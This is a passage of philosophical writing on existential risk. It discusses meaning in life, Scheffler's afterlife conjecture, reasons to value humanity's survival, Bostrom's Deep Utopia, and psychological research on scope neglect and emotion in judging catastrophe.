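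According to Wolf, people find meaning when they love something worthy of love and engage with it in a positive way. Somebody who is bored by everything she does lacks this meaning, however valuable her work. So does somebody who happily smokes cannabis all day, because the activity isn't worth that much devotion. Wolf also requires a person to act on what they love, such as by creating, protecting or honouring it, so admiring it from a distance isn't enough. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) illustrate this with three of Wolf's characters. The Blob is passive, the Useless is busy with things of no value, and the Bankrupt devotes himself to a good project that comes to nothing, like a scientist whose rival announces the same discovery just before he finishes.

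Wolf accepts that the phrase "worthy of love" implies objective standards, so a person's own opinion doesn't settle whether her project is worthwhile. Her view faces the same charge of elitism as objective-list theories, and a man who spends his retirement on crosswords may well feel insulted by it. But without some standard of worth, the bottle-top sorter would have a meaningful life as long as the drug made him love his bottle tops.

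In *Meaning in Life* (2013), Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher based in South Africa, tried to define the standard. He argued that a life is more meaningful the more a person uses her reason to engage with the fundamental conditions of human existence, which are those that explain or make possible a great deal else. Charles Darwin found a truth that explains countless facts about living things. Nelson Mandela helped to win a freedom that people need for almost everything they choose to do. Metz doesn't require a person to love her work, so a nurse who relieved pain for thirty years could have led a meaningful life even if the work bored her. Wolf would disagree about the nurse, but she can find more meaning than Metz can in an ordinary life spent on a garden and a few friends.

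### Whether meaning is part of wellbeing

An aid worker might leave a comfortable life to work in a refugee camp, where she is often miserable but does a lot of good. If meaning is part of wellbeing, her life may still be going well for her. If meaning is a separate value, she has given up some wellbeing for meaning.

Wolf's examples support separating meaning from well-being. She keeps rewriting an article because she wants the argument to be sound, and she neither knows nor cares whether the extra work is good for her. Events after death also support the distinction. If critics discover a forgotten painter a century after she died, her life may turn out to have been more significant than anyone thought, but it is hard to believe that the discovery made her life better for her.

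On the other side, Wolf describes meaning as something people have reason to want for themselves and for those they care about. A father who hopes his son's life will have meaning hopes for it for his son's sake. Stephen Darwall ties wellbeing to what people should want for someone's sake, so on his account meaning would be part of wellbeing almost by definition. Wolf could accept much of this, because her main claim is that meaning can't be reduced to morality or to happiness as people ordinarily understand it.

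The dispute affects anyone who ranks futures by total wellbeing. If meaning is part of wellbeing, Nick Bostrom's sum of 10^16 lives already includes it. If it isn't, he would need to add a term for it, and in both cases he needs to be able to measure meaning.

### Comparing and adding meaning

People compare how meaningful lives are, and they act on those comparisons. A woman may turn down a pleasant job to run a difficult school, accepting some unhappiness because she believes in the work. If the school made her unhappy enough she would leave, so she trades meaning against happiness, and a decision theorist could estimate the rate from her choices between gambles. Charities make comparisons across people. If a trust can give one person a worthwhile vocation or give equally worthwhile vocations to four, most trustees would choose the four, and they could hardly explain why without adding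 up the value of the vocations.

The best case against addition begins with how rough these comparisons are. Wolf lists Einstein and Mother Teresa among her examples of meaningful lives, but there may be no answer to which life had more meaning, and one more good paper by Einstein wouldn't settle it. The woman who couldn't choose between the school and the research ship faced the same problem. These cases suggest that people can often rank meaningful lives without having a unit to measure them in.

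The meaning in one person's life can also depend on what other people have done. Suppose, unrealistically, that meaning came only from being the first to discover something important, and that there were only a thousand such discoveries to make. A civilisation of ten billion people would then contain no more meaning than one of a billion, because each person's chance of making a discovery would be a tenth as large. Most projects aren't limited in this way. Every additional child, for example, needs somebody to bring it up. A person who adds up the value of lives can handle both cases by valuing each life in the context of the population it belongs to, but she can't just multiply the value of a typical life today by 10^16.

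Stefan Riedener argues in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), a collection by supporters and critics, that people have a reason to care less about far-future people than about their contemporaries, because caring equally about both would make their own lives less authentic and less meaningful. A longtermist could reply, as Peter Railton might, that a government can give future people equal weight while its citizens go on loving the people around them. This is a good reply for governments, but it doesn't help a young woman wondering whether to spend her whole career on people she can never know.

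### An asteroid and a world without births

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people already depend on those who will live after them, although they hardly notice it. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He doesn't believe in any other kind.

In Scheffler's first thought experiment, you know that you will live a normal span but that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler doubts that many people would be indifferent just because they wouldn't be there to see it. If he is right, people care about more than their own experiences, as Robert Nozick concluded from his experience machine. Scheffler also doubts that people would calculate whether the end of all torture and injustice might outweigh the end of all love and joy. He thinks they would simply be dismayed, because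 valuing something nearly always involves wanting it to last, and the asteroid would destroy everything people value at once.

Scheffler then asks which activities would still seem worth doing. Cancer research would seem less worthwhile, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help people only for a short time. The same is true of many political reforms, building projects and efforts to protect the environment. Few people would want children who were certain to die within a month of their parents' deaths. Scheffler is less sure about novelists and historians, who may need future readers. He expects comfort and pleasure to be the least affected.

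Scheffler agrees that it would be sensible for these people to give up goals they couldn't reach, but he finds it more interesting that they were pursuing those goals in the first place. Cancer researchers work cheerfully towards cures that they don't expect to see. The work would seem pointless to them if everyone else were going to die out, even though the prospect of their own deaths doesn't make it seem so.

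The asteroid also kills everyone you love who is still alive, and horror at their deaths could explain the whole reaction. Scheffler removes that explanation with a second thought experiment, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). Everyone has become infertile, and there has been no recorded birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early. The only people missing are unknown people who would have been born later. In the novel, most people sink into apathy and even lose interest in sex. The government hopes the infertility will pass, so it opens national porn shops to revive that interest.

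Scheffler assumes only that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. He calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture. He infers from it that, in one respect, the existence of unknown future people matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and world leaders have never treated this as a crisis, but an end to births would be a catastrophe.

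Scheffler claims only that people rely more on humanity's future than on their own for their sense that other things matter, not that they would generally sacrifice more for humanity than for themselves. He does think the motive to preserve humanity would also be stronger in one case, where someone must choose between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human on Earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitating. This isn't a clean test of concern for future people, because anyone who chose the longer life would immediately lose all their friends and spend the rest of it alone.

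Scheffler distinguishes people's confidence that things matter from whether those things actually matter. Suppose a drug could make everyone in the infertile world believe that babies were on the way. He thinks people considering the drug would expect it to make their work seem worthwhile again, but not to make it so. They must therefore believe that the value of their work depends on humanity's actual future. Scheffler finds it implausible that they are mistaken about cancer research, but he is less certain about, for example, a historian who gives up a planned study of Bulgarian military history. He also makes exceptions for relief from severe pain, which would matter as much as ever, and friendship, which would keep much of its importance.

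### Replies from Wolf, Frankfurt and others

Oxford University Press published the lectures as a book in 2013, with replies by four philosophers. According to *Death and the Afterlife*, a review that shares the book's title, Wolf accepted that news of extinction would disorient people at first but saw no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Her own theory of meaning explains why, since a woman who visits the brother she loves in hospital is engaging with someone worthy of love, whether or not anybody will be alive in two hundred years.

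Harry Frankfurt thought that whatever people value for its own sake, including much besides comfort and pleasure, could stay important even if humanity were about to end. A string quartet, for example, is no worse for being among the last that anyone will play. He also questioned whether the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies, since natural selection may have given people that wish. Scheffler had already argued in his lectures that a desire can be genuine even if evolution explains it, as with parental love. On grounds similar to Wolf's, Trisel (2004) had argued that earlier writers greatly exaggerated when they called life without future generations empty and pointless.

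Wolf's reply is about how people ought to react to humanity's coming extinction, while the afterlife conjecture is about how they would react. Both could be right if people would despair but shouldn't. But her reply weakens Scheffler's case as a reason to prevent extinction. If the last generation could lead good lives by concentrating on beauty, wisdom and kindness, people alive now need future generations less than he supposes. They might still have good reason to be sad if nobody came after them.

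The comparison between our own survival and that of future people has a separate flaw. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that everybody in the infertile world is going to die and nobody will replace them, so people may be reacting to the combination. He illustrates the mistake with figures like these:

| Present people live on indefinitely | New generations keep coming | Value people place on this |
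|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 11,000 |
| No | Yes | 10,000 |
| No | No | 100 |

Future generations may seem to matter more in the table only because it removes our own indefinite survival first. That loss lowers the value by 1,000, and then losing future generations lowers it by 9,900. The table leaves out the case in which present people live on and no new people are born. If people valued that case at 10,000 too, losing future generations first would lower the value by only 1,000, and then losing our own survival would lower it by 9,900. Hiller compares this to a traveller who carries apples and oranges across a desert and can survive on either. If she loses the apples, and later loses the oranges too and dies, this doesn't show that the oranges were worth more.

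Hiller also finds other causes for the misery of the novel's characters. They hoard goods because no younger people will look after them in old age. Scheffler considers this problem in his lectures and still expects despair even if robots provided the care. Neither has observed people in this situation. In his review of the book, Berel Dov Lerner (2015) complains that Scheffler cites no psychological research. He doubts that people would despair at all, since they tend to turn to religion when reason leaves no hope. Lerner also thinks that in the asteroid scenario he would take great care of his own safety.

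Scheffler admits he can't solve another difficulty. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a boy called Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Nearly everyone laughs at him. But if homework would be pointless with humanity ending in eighty years, it isn't obvious why it has a point when the end is billions of years away. Scheffler suggests that people can't fit such vast periods into the way they judge what matters. Wolf thinks Alvy should do his homework in either case.

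Mark Johnston, another philosopher, compared Scheffler's reasoning to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's returns come from later investors. Suppose one generation's activities are worthwhile only if the next generation's are. The last generation has no successors, so its activities are worthless, and therefore so are those of the generation before it, and so on back to the present. Scheffler can avoid this conclusion because he holds that only some activities depend on the future for their worth. The last people on Earth could still ease each other's pain and be good friends, so the generation before them would have successors whose activities were worthwhile.

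### Reasons that don't come from adding up lives

Extinction would involve billions of deaths, but billions of people now alive will die anyway. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference seems to be whether others survive them. Bostrom thinks this matters because an enormous number of good lives could follow. Philosophers who don't want to rely on the number of future lives have offered several other reasons to want humanity to survive.

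Scheffler gave some reasons to want humanity to survive in a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). If the value of our activities depends on humanity having a future, we have an interest in its survival. Many people also love humanity and want it to flourish for its own sake. He also sees a form of reciprocity, because future people will owe their existence to us and we owe them part of the value of what we do. Wolf's reply weakens his appeals to interest and reciprocity, which both require that we depend on future people. It doesn't weaken his appeal to love, since a man can want his grandchildren to outlive him without thinking his life would be pointless if they didn't.

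In *On the survival of humanity* (2020), Johann Frick, a philosopher then at Princeton, argues that we should want humanity to survive because it has final value, as a great work of art or a wonder of nature might. Trying to keep humanity going is the right response to that value. Someone who values a cathedral in this way wants it to stay standing but doesn't necessarily want a second one. Frick contrasts this with the view that we should want humanity to survive because we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives.

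Frick's approach is attractive to people who hold what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the thought that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. If that is right, Bostrom's 10^16 future lives are no reason to prevent extinction. The philosopher John Broome argued that the intuition leads to trouble. Suppose Adam, who exists, has a wellbeing of 6, and compare three worlds:

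- In A, Adam lives at 6 and nobody else exists.
- In B, Adam lives at 6 and Eve lives at 1.
- In C, Adam and Eve both live at 4.

The intuition implies that B is no worse than A, since B only adds Eve. C is better than B, because its total is higher and it is more equal. So C can't be worse than A. If it were, B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in that Adam has lost 2 units and Eve exists. Eve's existence was supposed to be neutral, but it has offset Adam's loss. Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out harms. Someone who values humanity as Frick does can want to prevent extinction without solving this problem.

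G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, defended keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with better ones. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he describes a bias towards keeping a valuable thing because it is that particular thing, or because of its relation to a particular person. A widow might refuse to exchange her wedding ring for a finer one, and might also object if the town council replaced a good old bridge with a slightly more beautiful one. Cohen called this attitude an expensive taste because people who have it give up some value to keep existing valuable things. He didn't claim that it outweighs everything else.

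Philosophers disagree about what could justify Cohen's bias. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, defends a version based on harm to the object itself. Destroying the bridge would be bad for the bridge, but failing to build its replacement would harm no object, because the replacement would never exist. The idea of harming an object may sound odd for a bridge, but it is more natural for a species or a people. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a psychological explanation. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and breaking an attachment hurts. On Quigley's account, this gives nobody a reason to protect an object that nobody is attached to.

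Toby Ord gives several more reasons in *The Precipice*. People inherited language, medicine and institutions from thousands of generations, and might repay them by passing these on. He takes this idea from Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Ord also judges humanity as if it were one person, and finds it as reckless as an adolescent who risks the rest of his life for a thrill. Finally, if there is no other intelligent life, humanity may be the only part of the universe that can wonder about the stars or tell right from wrong. Each argument has a weakness. The dead may not have wanted what Ord wants for them, a species can't be prudent in the way a person can, and the argument about the universe would be much weaker if astronomers found another civilisation.

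### Survival, growth or replacement

These reasons support different futures. Suppose humanity could continue at its present size, grow to trillions by settling the galaxy, or stop having children so that posthumans with better lives could replace it.

| Reason | Continue | Grow | Be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | Yes, if lives are good | Yes | Yes, if the total is higher |
| Our own projects need successors | Yes | No | Only if the successors carry them on |
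| Love of humanity | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Humanity's final value | Yes | No | Depends on what "humanity" means |
| Keeping existing valuable things | Yes | No | No, unless the gain is large |
| Debt to the past | Yes | No | Only if they keep the inheritance |
| Cosmic significance | Yes, if we are alone | No | Yes, if they can reason morally |

A "no" in the column for growth means only that the reason doesn't support growth for its own sake. Someone who holds that reason might still want settlements on other planets in case an asteroid hits Earth.

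The answers about replacement are the least certain. An article in Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Most people mean terminal extinction when they talk about human extinction. Bostrom's definition of humanity allows for successors, so he could regard it as a success if *Homo sapiens* disappeared but left successors.

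Scheffler doubts that most people would be satisfied. He thinks a new species of nonhuman persons might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but not as good as the survival of our own species. According to Lerner, he also concedes that human survival might not help if our descendants were thoroughly depraved. So both the species and its values matter to him. According to *‘Humanity’*, Frick leaves a similar question open because he gives no positive account of what humanity's survival consists in.

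Cohen's bias is the clearest reason against replacement, but it is much stronger against sudden replacement than against gradual change. If people altered their genes a little in each generation, they might have posthuman descendants after ten thousand years without anyone destroying anything. Quigley's version would be even weaker against gradual change, because each generation would be attached to its own children, however unusual they were by our standards.

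None of this prevents an analyst from calculating. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge acts by their outcomes can explain many of Cohen's cases by letting a thing's history contribute to its final value. An analyst could likewise assign a value to humanity's survival and multiply it by a probability. But her result would be very different from Bostrom's. Suppose she considered humanity's survival as important as saving ten billion lives, whatever the size of the future population. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth

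10^10 lives × 10^-8 = 100 lives,

and not the hundred million in Bostrom's cautious estimate. A hundred lives is still a good reason to fund a modest programme. It isn't a reason to neglect most other good causes, and she could give a larger answer only by defending a larger value than ten billion lives.

### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom writes at length about the future he hoped for in his earlier work. He imagines that people develop superintelligent machines safely and use them well. No practical purpose then requires human effort, and people can alter human nature at will. Bostrom asks what the point of human existence would be in such a world. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that a utopia is "deep" when it has hardly any practical problems left. In a shallow utopia, people still have problems but handle them better, for example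 by sharing scarce goods fairly.

The loss would go well beyond paid work. People now run to stay fit, study to gain knowledge, and comfort their children because somebody has to. In Bostrom's solved world, a pill could keep them fit, a machine could put the knowledge into their heads, and a robot might be better at comforting the children. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) calls this loss an "existentialist threat", in contrast to the existential threats in his earlier book *Superintelligence*. The threat closely resembles Schuster and Woods's worry about a game that a program always wins, so they can't fairly accuse Bostrom of never considering that problem.

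Bostrom offers several partial answers. People in such a world could still have great pleasure and rich experiences, and do things, such as dancing, for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as players do when they agree to the rules of a game. They could also have purposes that come from other people and tradition, such as honouring a dead friend in the way she would have wanted.

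Scheffler's lectures give a reason to doubt the answer about games, although he was writing about infertility. He thinks games create a "bubble" in which things matter by agreement, and that people enjoy them partly as a relief from things that matter outside. Somebody who has spent all day trying to buy a house may enjoy buying a plastic hotel in a board game. If nothing outside the game were difficult or important, players might have nothing to seek relief from. Scheffler isn't sure of this, and also considers that people who had lost the things that matter outside games might be grateful for an imitation of them.

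On Metz's theory, the solved world would offer people less meaning, because machines would presumably make the fundamental discoveries. Human researchers would be like Wolf's Bankrupt scientist, always beaten to the result. Wolf's reasons of love would be less affected. A robot might be more cheerful company for Wolf's brother than she is, but he may want a visit from his sister, which no robot can provide. How much meaning the solved world could contain therefore depends on how many of people's projects need a particular person, as the visit does, and how many machines could do instead, as with the research.

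Some reviewers wanted a more definite answer. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a blog post, quotes several of them, including one who complains that Bostrom builds up to his main question at length, then runs out of time on page 427 and leaves it unanswered. The same reviewer says he surveys all the possible answers and avoids the harder task of making specific predictions. The request for predictions is a little unfair, since Bostrom is mainly asking what would be worth doing, not what people will do. But he needs an answer to support his earlier work, which counted permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Anyone who suspects that the solved world would be empty of meaning has reason to doubt that failing to reach it would be a disaster.

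## Emotion in judging catastrophe: error or evidence

A person may suspect that Bostrom's solved world would be empty, not because she has an argument but because she feels dread when she imagines living there. Bostrom has some reason to tell her to distrust that dread, since he thinks disasters are harder to prevent because people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the size of the disaster. Sabine Roeser, a philosopher of technology at Delft, would ask what the dread is about, because she thinks emotions can reveal things about a risk that calculation misses.

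### Feelings that don't multiply

The field's best-known case for distrusting emotion is Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), written for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom co-edited. The chapter draws on psychologists' work on heuristics, the quick methods people use to reach judgements, and biases, the systematic errors those methods produce.

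One of his examples is a survey about migrating birds that mistake ponds of waste oil for water and drown. The researchers told one group of people that 2,000 birds died this way each year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. They asked what each household would pay to cover the ponds with nets. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, a pattern psychologists call scope neglect. The first group would pay four cents a bird, and the third less than a twentieth of a cent.

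The most widely accepted explanation, from Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues, is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and their feeling about that picture largely determines how much they will pay. Another explanation is that people pay for the warm glow of having done something, and they will pay about the same for that feeling however many birds they save.

People also show scope neglect when human lives are at stake. When researchers raised the death rate attributed to chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay to remove the risk rose by a factor of four. Other experiments suggest that people value lives on a roughly logarithmic scale. If concern were the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths, ten million deaths would score 7 and a hundred million would score 8, so the extra ninety million would add as much concern as an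 increase from one death to ten.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people can favour saving fewer lives. They asked people to rate new airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Those who read that it would save 150 lives gave it an average of 10.4, while those who read that it would save 98 per cent of 150 lives gave it 13.6. The likely reason is that 98 per cent sounds nearly perfect, while 150 lives sounds vaguely good.

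Slovic has also studied what he calls psychic numbing. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he observes that most people will go to great trouble to rescue one person in need, yet become indifferent to somebody who is "one of many". He concludes that people can't rely on moral feeling to make governments act against genocide, and must turn to moral argument and international law.

This research counts against the broadest form of the criticism, that the field treats people as rational calculators. Yudkowsky describes people who can't multiply, and he doesn't blame only their emotions. In one experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the answers to factual questions, such as how many eggs the United States produces. About 20 of the 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Seven internationally known engineers did no better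 when they estimated how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing the answer, but none did. Yudkowsky also cites his own earlier estimate of a 90 per cent chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, which he later called "complete gibberish".

A critic can reply that Yudkowsky still judges people by the standard of a rational calculator, even if he thinks they fall short of it. So it matters whether the people in these experiments were making mistakes.

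### What the mistakes were

In the bird survey, that is less clear than it looks. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route: "much less than 1 percent" in the first version, "less than 1 percent" in the second and about 2 per cent in the third. A respondent who cared about the duck population's survival, not about each duck, could reasonably have regarded all three losses as small, and her answer would then reflect a view about what matters in nature.

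The economists who ran the survey blamed the method. In *Experimental Contingent Values for Reducing Environmental Damage from Oil Spills*, which reports a companion experiment, they conclude that such surveys don't accurately measure the value people place on things they never use. If they are right, most people had no price in mind for preventing a duck from drowning and made one up when asked.

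The airport result is harder to excuse, since saving 150 lives is better than saving 147 on any view. But each person saw only one description, so nobody chose 147 lives over 150, and anyone who saw both would presumably notice which number was larger. The experiment shows that people judge a number badly when they have nothing to compare it with. That is a good reason to give them a comparison, but not to ignore what they feel once they have one.

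### Nearly everyone or everyone

Derek Parfit's thought experiment compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. He thought the greater difference was between the two wars, but predicted that most people would see it between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They first asked 183 Americans about extinction alone, and 78 per cent said that it would be bad. Then they asked other groups to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 so that recovery would seem more plausible.

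Participants who put no catastrophe first and extinction last went on to say which of the two differences was greater in terms of badness. Schubert and his colleagues counted someone as finding extinction uniquely bad if she chose the second difference. Besides the basic version, they wrote four others:

- The victims are zebras.
- The catastrophe makes 80 or 100 per cent of people sterile instead of killing them.
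- A reminder asks participants to consider the long-term consequences, and points out that humanity could recover from the smaller disaster but not from extinction.
- Humanity, if it survives, goes on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

They gave one of the five versions to each of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They gave the first and last versions to 196 Oxford students, and to 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited this last group mainly through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

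| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people do not find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues explain this by saying that people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths. They expected people to feel less for zebras, and less for people who become sterile than for people who die. More participants found extinction uniquely bad in these versions, although the American result for sterility narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of reminding participants about the long-term consequences suggests that people also overlook them unless prompted.

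But the basic result needn't involve sympathy. The first catastrophe kills 80 of every 100 people, and killing everyone would add another 20. Someone who felt nothing and only counted deaths would say the first difference was four times as great. Her arithmetic would be correct, but she would have left out people who don't exist yet, as some philosophers think she should.

The other versions also changed more than one thing. People may value zebras mainly as a species and each other mainly as individuals, which would make them more worried about the last fifth of the zebras. In the sterility version nobody dies early, so it resembles the infertile world in which Samuel Scheffler expects general despair. Yet 53 per cent of the Britons and 71 per cent of the Americans still thought the first step was greater, perhaps because they were thinking of several billion people who could never have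 children. The version with a very good future told participants that extinction would also destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the happiness of future people may not explain the whole increase.

Schubert and his colleagues also excluded anyone who didn't rank the outcomes as expected, which removed a third of the Oxford students who saw the basic version. Some of those students may have thought that a world of bereaved survivors would be worse than a world with nobody in it, which is also a view about catastrophe.

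In both national samples, people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* cautiously suggests that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view. In a blog post of the same title, Schubert (2019) describes laypeople's views as "relatively unstable". If reading a few sentences can raise the share in Britain who find extinction uniquely bad from 23 to 50 per cent, we can't infer from either figure what people would think after a month of discussion.

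People who read the reminder had another fact to consider, but no instruction to care less about the victims. They were about twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad as those who read the basic version. This suggests that people can give the future more weight without suppressing their sympathy for those who die.

### Teaching people to multiply

If people give extinction too little priority because they can't do the arithmetic, lessons in arithmetic should help. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tried such lessons in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They had already found that people don't think extinction is very unlikely. The median estimate of the chance that it happens within about a century was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. For extinction to become society's highest priority, people said the chance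 would have to be higher, with medians of 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. Americans who ranked eight issues put extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

In one experiment, half of a sample of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk to a city of one million people, which was meant to make them notice how much larger the stakes of extinction are. It seemed to work, since the median probability they required was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the other half. But when dividing limited resources between extinction and other problems, they gave extinction no more priority than the other half did.

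In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. They practised on cases such as a volcano that is unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands, and 85 per cent got at least two of three exercises right. The researchers then told them to use the method. The trained participants' priorities were almost identical to those of the untrained group, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the untrained group.

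Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, or that people may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction. They also acknowledge that they didn't closely examine whether people care more about those suffering now. Someone who does could pass the test on the volcano and still put healthcare first.

She might even be applying the lesson correctly. The expected value of a policy depends on how much it would lower the risk, not on how high the risk is. If nobody can do anything about a 30 per cent chance of extinction, the calculation gives no reason to spend money on it, while a tiny risk that costs little to remove may be well worth the money. Most participants thought that society could reduce the risk of extinction somewhat, but nobody told them by how much or at what price.

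### What sympathy and indignation notice

Suppose a hundred climbers each run a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying this year, and a hundred villagers run the same chance because a company has built a cheap dam upstream. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases:

100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

Most people would feel indignant on behalf of the villagers but not the climbers. The climbers chose their risk and enjoy climbing, whereas the company imposed a risk on the villagers and keeps the money it saved. A calculation that multiplies probability by the number of deaths leaves out this difference.

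Roeser has defended this use of emotion in two books, *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011) and *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018). On her view, emotions such as sympathy and indignation are ways of noticing morally important features of a risk, including whether people agreed to it and whether those who bear it also benefit. An expert who dismisses the villagers' anger as ignorance of statistics may therefore be missing a moral problem that the villagers have noticed.

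An analyst could answer by adding consent and fairness to the list of what matters, and counting a death from the dam as worse than a death on the mountain. Roeser need not object, since her claim is about how the analyst finds out what belongs on the list. The villagers recognized through their anger that consent and fairness mattered, before the analyst did.

Roeser (2026), in *The Existential Risks of Nuclear Weapons*, applies this approach to the doctrine that nuclear powers keep the peace by threatening each other with destruction. She calls the reasoning behind it "hyperrational" and compares it to chess. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz had argued that nuclear weapons bring peace. Roeser replies that he wrote mainly from the point of view of the nuclear powers, while countries without such weapons still suffered wars that those powers fought or sponsored. She thinks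 feelings of care, compassion and responsibility show what is wrong with such a one-sided view and should guide engineers as well as politicians.

Someone who felt no compassion could check that these wars happened, but might never think to do so if he saw the world as a game between two players. Here emotion directs attention to the wars, and ordinary historical evidence then shows that they happened.

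However, Roeser chooses emotions that suit her argument. She imagines that leaders under attack might accept defeat out of concern for humanity rather than strike back. They might equally feel rage and want revenge, and they would then also feel that they had recognized something, that the enemy deserves to suffer. Anyone who trusts compassion but not rage needs a reason that doesn't come from either emotion.

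### Fear as a way of finding out

Hans Jonas gave fear a similar role in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He thought that people recognise evils more readily than goods, and often learn what they value only when they see it in danger. Someone may give no thought to free speech until a government starts arresting people for what they say. In the method Jonas called a "heuristics of fear", people should first imagine the distant effects of their technology, and then try to feel an appropriate fear on behalf of those who would suffer them. This fear takes effort, unlike the fear of somebody who hears a noise downstairs, because the people in danger haven't been born and the danger won't reach whoever is imagining it.

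The method can reveal what a person values, but it can't show that he is right to value it. Many slaveholders, for example, were terrified of abolition. Jonas also held that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to a prediction of disaster than to a prediction of success. People often can't apply this decision rule, because each option may come with its own prediction of disaster. A government that bans research on dangerous viruses avoids one disaster but may make it more likely that a natural plague arrives and nobody has a vaccine.

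Günther Anders thought the main problem was that people feel too little fear. In his view, people can now make far more than they can imagine, and imagine more than they can feel. A crew can drop a bomb that kills a hundred thousand people, more than anyone can mourn. Anders thought faith in progress made this worse, because people who expect history to keep improving find it hard to believe that it could stop. He called this "blindness to the apocalypse."

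Slovic's research supports much of this, but he and Anders recommend different remedies. Slovic wants laws and institutions that will work even when people feel nothing. Anders wanted people to stretch their imaginations until their feelings came closer to matching what they were able to do. Neither remedy has a strong record. Slovic himself says the 1948 Genocide Convention hasn't been effective. Thinking first about a doomed city changed the figures Coleman's participants gave, but not their priorities. But that was a brief exercise with percentages, and the remedy Anders had in mind was closer to a lifetime's practice.

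*Nuclear existentialism*, an article on philosophers who wrote about the bomb, groups Anders with Karl Jaspers and Hans Morgenthau. It argues that these writers made fear of the bomb a necessary condition for people finally to become free, and so treated history as if it were heading towards a goal. This is a fair warning to anyone who finds fear ennobling, since people can fear nuclear war without learning anything from that fear.

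Yudkowsky is closer to Anders than his subject suggests. He describes people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer but who discuss human extinction "with perfect calm", although it would include that child's death. Some even say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Yudkowsky admits that this is only his observation. But he regards the calm as the mistake, so he can't believe that emotion is always what distorts people's judgement. Calling these people numb implies that they should feel more than they do, or at least act as though they did.

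### When a feeling responds to a reason

Fear can respond to a vivid picture as well as to real unfairness. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, business students who were due to visit Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group offered an average of $17.19 to cover only the flight home, another offered $13.90 to cover the flights in both directions, and a third offered $7.44 to cover the entire trip, flights included. The students probably felt more fear when the insurance covered less because a bomb on a plane is easier to picture than an attack at some unspecified point in a trip.

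One way to tell the two kinds of fear apart is to change one feature of the case at a time. The villagers' indignation should fade if they voted for the dam in return for cheap electricity, but not if a newspaper takes its photograph of the dam off the front page. If both predictions hold, that is good evidence that the villagers are responding to how the company treated them. If the indignation disappears with the photograph, the photograph was probably causing most of it. The students fail a test of this kind, because adding risks to the policy should never have lowered its price.

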